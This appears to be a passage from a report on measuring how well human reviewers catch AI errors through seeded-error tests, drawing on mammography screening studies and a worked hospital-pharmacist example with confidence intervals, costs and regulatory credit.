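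People who read mammograms for the UK's National Health Service must take part in a testing scheme called PERFORMS or an equivalent, according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*. PERFORMS offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, including difficult cancers, benign cases and normal cases (*Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023)). Typically about a third are cancers. The organizers know the true diagnoses, so they can count the cancers a reader misses and the healthy women a reader would needlessly recall.

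Readers see how they did on each case at the end of the set, and later how they compare with their peers. If a reader scores far below the others, the scheme flags them for follow-up, such as a review of their practice or further training.

The scores predict real performance only weakly. Among 452 readers in England, those who found more cancers in PERFORMS also tended to find more in actual screening, with a correlation of 0.18. The 56 readers whom the scheme flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for the others.

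The PERFORMS test may be a better guide to skill than the correlation suggests, because chance probably makes the link look weaker than it is. A reader who was the first to examine 4,500 mammograms over three years would find about 35 cancers on average, but could easily find 29 or 41 by chance. Even so, a hospital could not use a PERFORMS score to work out what share of cancers a reader finds in practice.

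How well a test predicts real work also seems to depend on the cases it includes. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 US radiologists sets of 109 mammograms. The correlation between sensitivity in the test and in practice was 0.46 for sets with 15 relatively hard-to-find cancers and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. The first figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), but it supports making seeded errors both rare and difficult. Even in the 15-cancer sets, cancers made up 14% of cases, far more than in ordinary screening.

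In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a follow-up of 41 readers, those who found more cancers in the test later had larger increases in their detection rate in real screening, but so did those who cleared fewer healthy women. Some of these readers may simply have been more willing to recall women.

Test sets can also help reduce false alarms. In October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to teach readers which features do not need further investigation. Among 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after it, the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. An organization with too many false overrides could try a similar set of AI outputs that look suspicious but are correct.

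### How to run a seeded-error test

Suppose a hospital wants credit for pharmacists who review an AI system's prescriptions. It could test them as follows:

1. **Collect known failures.** The hospital and the developer gather wrong prescriptions that the system has produced, such as doses too high for a patient with poor kidney function. They sort them by type and severity. Someone with no stake in the result chooses which to use, because the developer would benefit from obvious errors.
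2. **Make the cases realistic.** Each wrong prescription appears in the system's usual format, with the patient information a pharmacist would normally have. A clumsy edit could give the error away, as visible flaws do in airport images.
3. **Keep errors rare.** If the system gets one prescription in 100 wrong, about one in 100 test cases should be wrong. In live work, seeded errors come on top of real ones, so seeding one case in 100 would double the number of errors the pharmacists see.
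4. **Include correct prescriptions.** Experts confirm that they are correct, and the hospital counts how many the pharmacists wrongly change. Some should be unusual but right, such as a high dose with a good reason behind it.
5. **Use the normal workload.** Pharmacists work at their usual speed with the usual interruptions, and the test includes night shifts and new staff.
6. **Check the final prescription.** A pharmacist who rejects a wrong dose and replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error.
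7. **Repeat the test after each update.** The new version needs seeded errors of its own, because the update may have removed the ones that pharmacists found easiest to catch.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If the pharmacists catch 59 of 59 seeded errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that their catch rate is at least 95%. If their true catch rate were exactly 95%, they would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching them all, and a lower rate would make that chance smaller. As with the drivers in a simulator, catching 29 out of 29 would support a rate of at least 90%, the usual limit for plant operators.

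However, a test that allows no misses is hard to pass. Pharmacists who really caught 99% of errors would still miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. If the hospital used 93 errors, it could allow one miss with the same confidence.

Suppose pharmacists review 2,000 prescriptions in a test, 100 of them wrong, and catch 80 of the wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 71% to 87%. A catch rate of 80% gives a risk reduction factor of 5, but a cautious regulator would use the lower end of the interval, which gives about 3.5.

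False overrides reduce the credit further. Suppose the pharmacists also wrongly change 10 of the 1,900 correct prescriptions. Their false override rate is then about 0.5%, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 1%. For 10,000 prescriptions of which the AI gets 500 wrong, the possible estimates are:

| Estimate | Errors missed | Errors added | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed catch rate, ignoring false overrides | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |
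| Cautious catch rate, ignoring false overrides | 144 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Observed catch rate and false override rate | 100 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Cautious catch rate and false override rate | 144 | 92 | 2.1 |

The last row is stricter than 95% confidence requires, because both rates are unlikely to be at the bad end of their intervals at once. A fair credit is probably between 2.1 and 3.3, well below the 5 the hospital might have claimed from its catch rate alone.

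These intervals assume that each catch or miss is independent, but some reviewers are much better than others. Among 110 mammogram readers from six countries who took one PERFORMS set, the share of cancers found ranged from none to all. If ten pharmacists each face ten seeded errors and differ moderately in skill, the 100 errors might provide only as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 67–89%, and the cautious factor, before accounting for false overrides, falls to about 3.

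Ten errors each are also far too few to judge individual pharmacists. A pharmacist who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The test also needs enough severe errors to measure how often pharmacists catch them. If only 20 of the 100 seeded errors could kill a patient and the pharmacists catch 16, their true catch rate for deadly errors could be as low as 58%.

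### Is the test worth the cost?

If each prescription takes two minutes to review, the 2,000 in the example take 67 hours, or less than seven hours for each of ten pharmacists. Most hospitals could spare that time. But if the AI errs only once in 100 prescriptions, a test with 100 errors at that rate needs 10,000 prescriptions and 333 hours. At one error in 1,000, it needs over 3,300 hours. A hospital could save time by making errors more common in the test than in real work, but the result would probably overstate the share of errors that pharmacists normally catch.

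*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that such experiments also need people who know how to design them, and that results may not apply in another setting. Small companies could struggle with both problems. A vendor could run one test for many customers, but pharmacists at a rushed hospital might do much worse than those in the test.

Cost is a weaker objection to a test required only for credit than to one that everyone must take. A company that finds the test too expensive could still use human reviewers without claiming that they reduce the risk, but it would then have to meet its other duties in full. Time spent on the test can also serve as training. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

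### Seeding errors in live care

An error seeded to test pharmacists' review must never reach a patient. If pharmacists catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, they approve the other 20, and the software has to block those before anyone dispenses the drugs. A fault in that software could cause the harm that review is supposed to prevent.

Testing with invented patients is much safer. The system could add them to the pharmacists' queue and identify each as invented as soon as the pharmacist had decided, before anyone called a doctor or prepared a drug. If one case in 100 were invented, the test would take about 1% of the pharmacists' review time. In an emergency department, even that delay might be unacceptable, and a simulation outside working hours would be better.

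Staff should know that the hospital seeds errors, but not which cases contain them. They also need some protection from misuse of the results. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats when a system fails, and a manager with a list of individual scores could easily use it to blame someone. With ten errors per person, the scores would be too imprecise to justify that.

### Do people behave differently in a test?

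Reviewers who know they are taking a test may be more careful, or less worried about the consequences of a mistake. Miglioretti and colleagues compared test results with the original readings of the same mammograms, most of them by other radiologists. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 72% to 83% in the tests and 73% to 83% in practice. But radiologists cleared 62% to 69% of healthy women in the tests, compared with 47% to 62% in practice.

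The selection of mammograms may explain part of that gap. In their ordinary work the radiologists cleared 91% of healthy women on average, so the test sets probably contained an unusually high number of cases that had looked suspicious the first time. Still, a regulator should be wary of a low false override rate from a test that reviewers knew about. Seeding errors into live work without telling reviewers largely avoids this problem, as long as the false cases look real.

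### Failures nobody foresaw

A seeded-error test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. Suppose pharmacists catch 80% of familiar errors but only 20% of new kinds, and new kinds make up 30% of the system's real errors. They then catch 62% of errors overall, so the risk reduction factor, before accounting for false overrides, is 2.6 instead of 5.

A hospital can roughly estimate this gap by keeping certain types of error out of its training and using them only in the test. This is still hard for a new system with few recorded failures, so the regulator should give less credit at first. As the hospital discovers new failures, it can add them to the test.

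Some decisions also lack a clear right answer. An employer can seed an error by making hiring software overlook a required qualification, but people may reasonably disagree about which of two qualified applicants is better. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises a similar problem with fairness, because no system can satisfy all of its definitions at once. Seeded errors could justify credit for catching clear mistakes, but not for preventing discrimination that shows up only across many decisions.

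### Evidence before and after a system goes into use

A regulator can ask for evidence before a system goes on sale, while people use it, or once the outcomes are known. Each kind of evidence leaves out something different:

| Method | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test before sale | Catch rate and false override rate on known errors | The customer's staff and workload may differ |
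| Seeded errors in live work | Catch rate under normal conditions | Covers only known kinds of error |
| Expert checks on a sample of live decisions | Real errors, including unexpected ones | Needs very large samples when errors are rare |
| Outcome tracking | Whether decisions turned out well | Slow, and some outcomes never become known |

Makers of image-reading software could often get a rough catch rate from the reader studies they already run before sale.

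Live sampling can find errors that nobody thought to seed, but it takes a lot of expert time. If the AI errs once in 100 outputs, experts have to recheck about 10,000 to find 100 errors and see how many the reviewers caught. The experts may also make the same mistakes as the reviewers. False overrides take much less time to find, because the experts need to recheck only the outputs that reviewers changed.

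The EDPS adds that sampling comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That would find more errors per hour of work, but the organization would have to adjust for the uneven sampling when calculating the catch rate.

Counting how often people follow a system is easier than testing their judgment, but it provides much less evidence about the quality of their review. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Testing officers on realistic invented cases with known answers could help show whether they defer too readily.

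Outcome tracking is the best check on whether review reduces harm, but it can take too long to guide decisions about a changing AI system. According to *Look how far we have come*, breast-screening programs in rich countries find roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, and can need several years of data to classify how well their readers perform. Banks that track overrides face similar delays while they wait to see which loans default.

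A regulator could combine these methods by granting provisional credit based on a test before sale, using the cautious end of the confidence intervals. To keep the credit, the organization using the system would have to seed errors in live work and test again after each update. If expert checks or outcomes later revealed a serious kind of error that the test had left out, the regulator could withdraw the credit for that kind until reviewers showed they could catch it.
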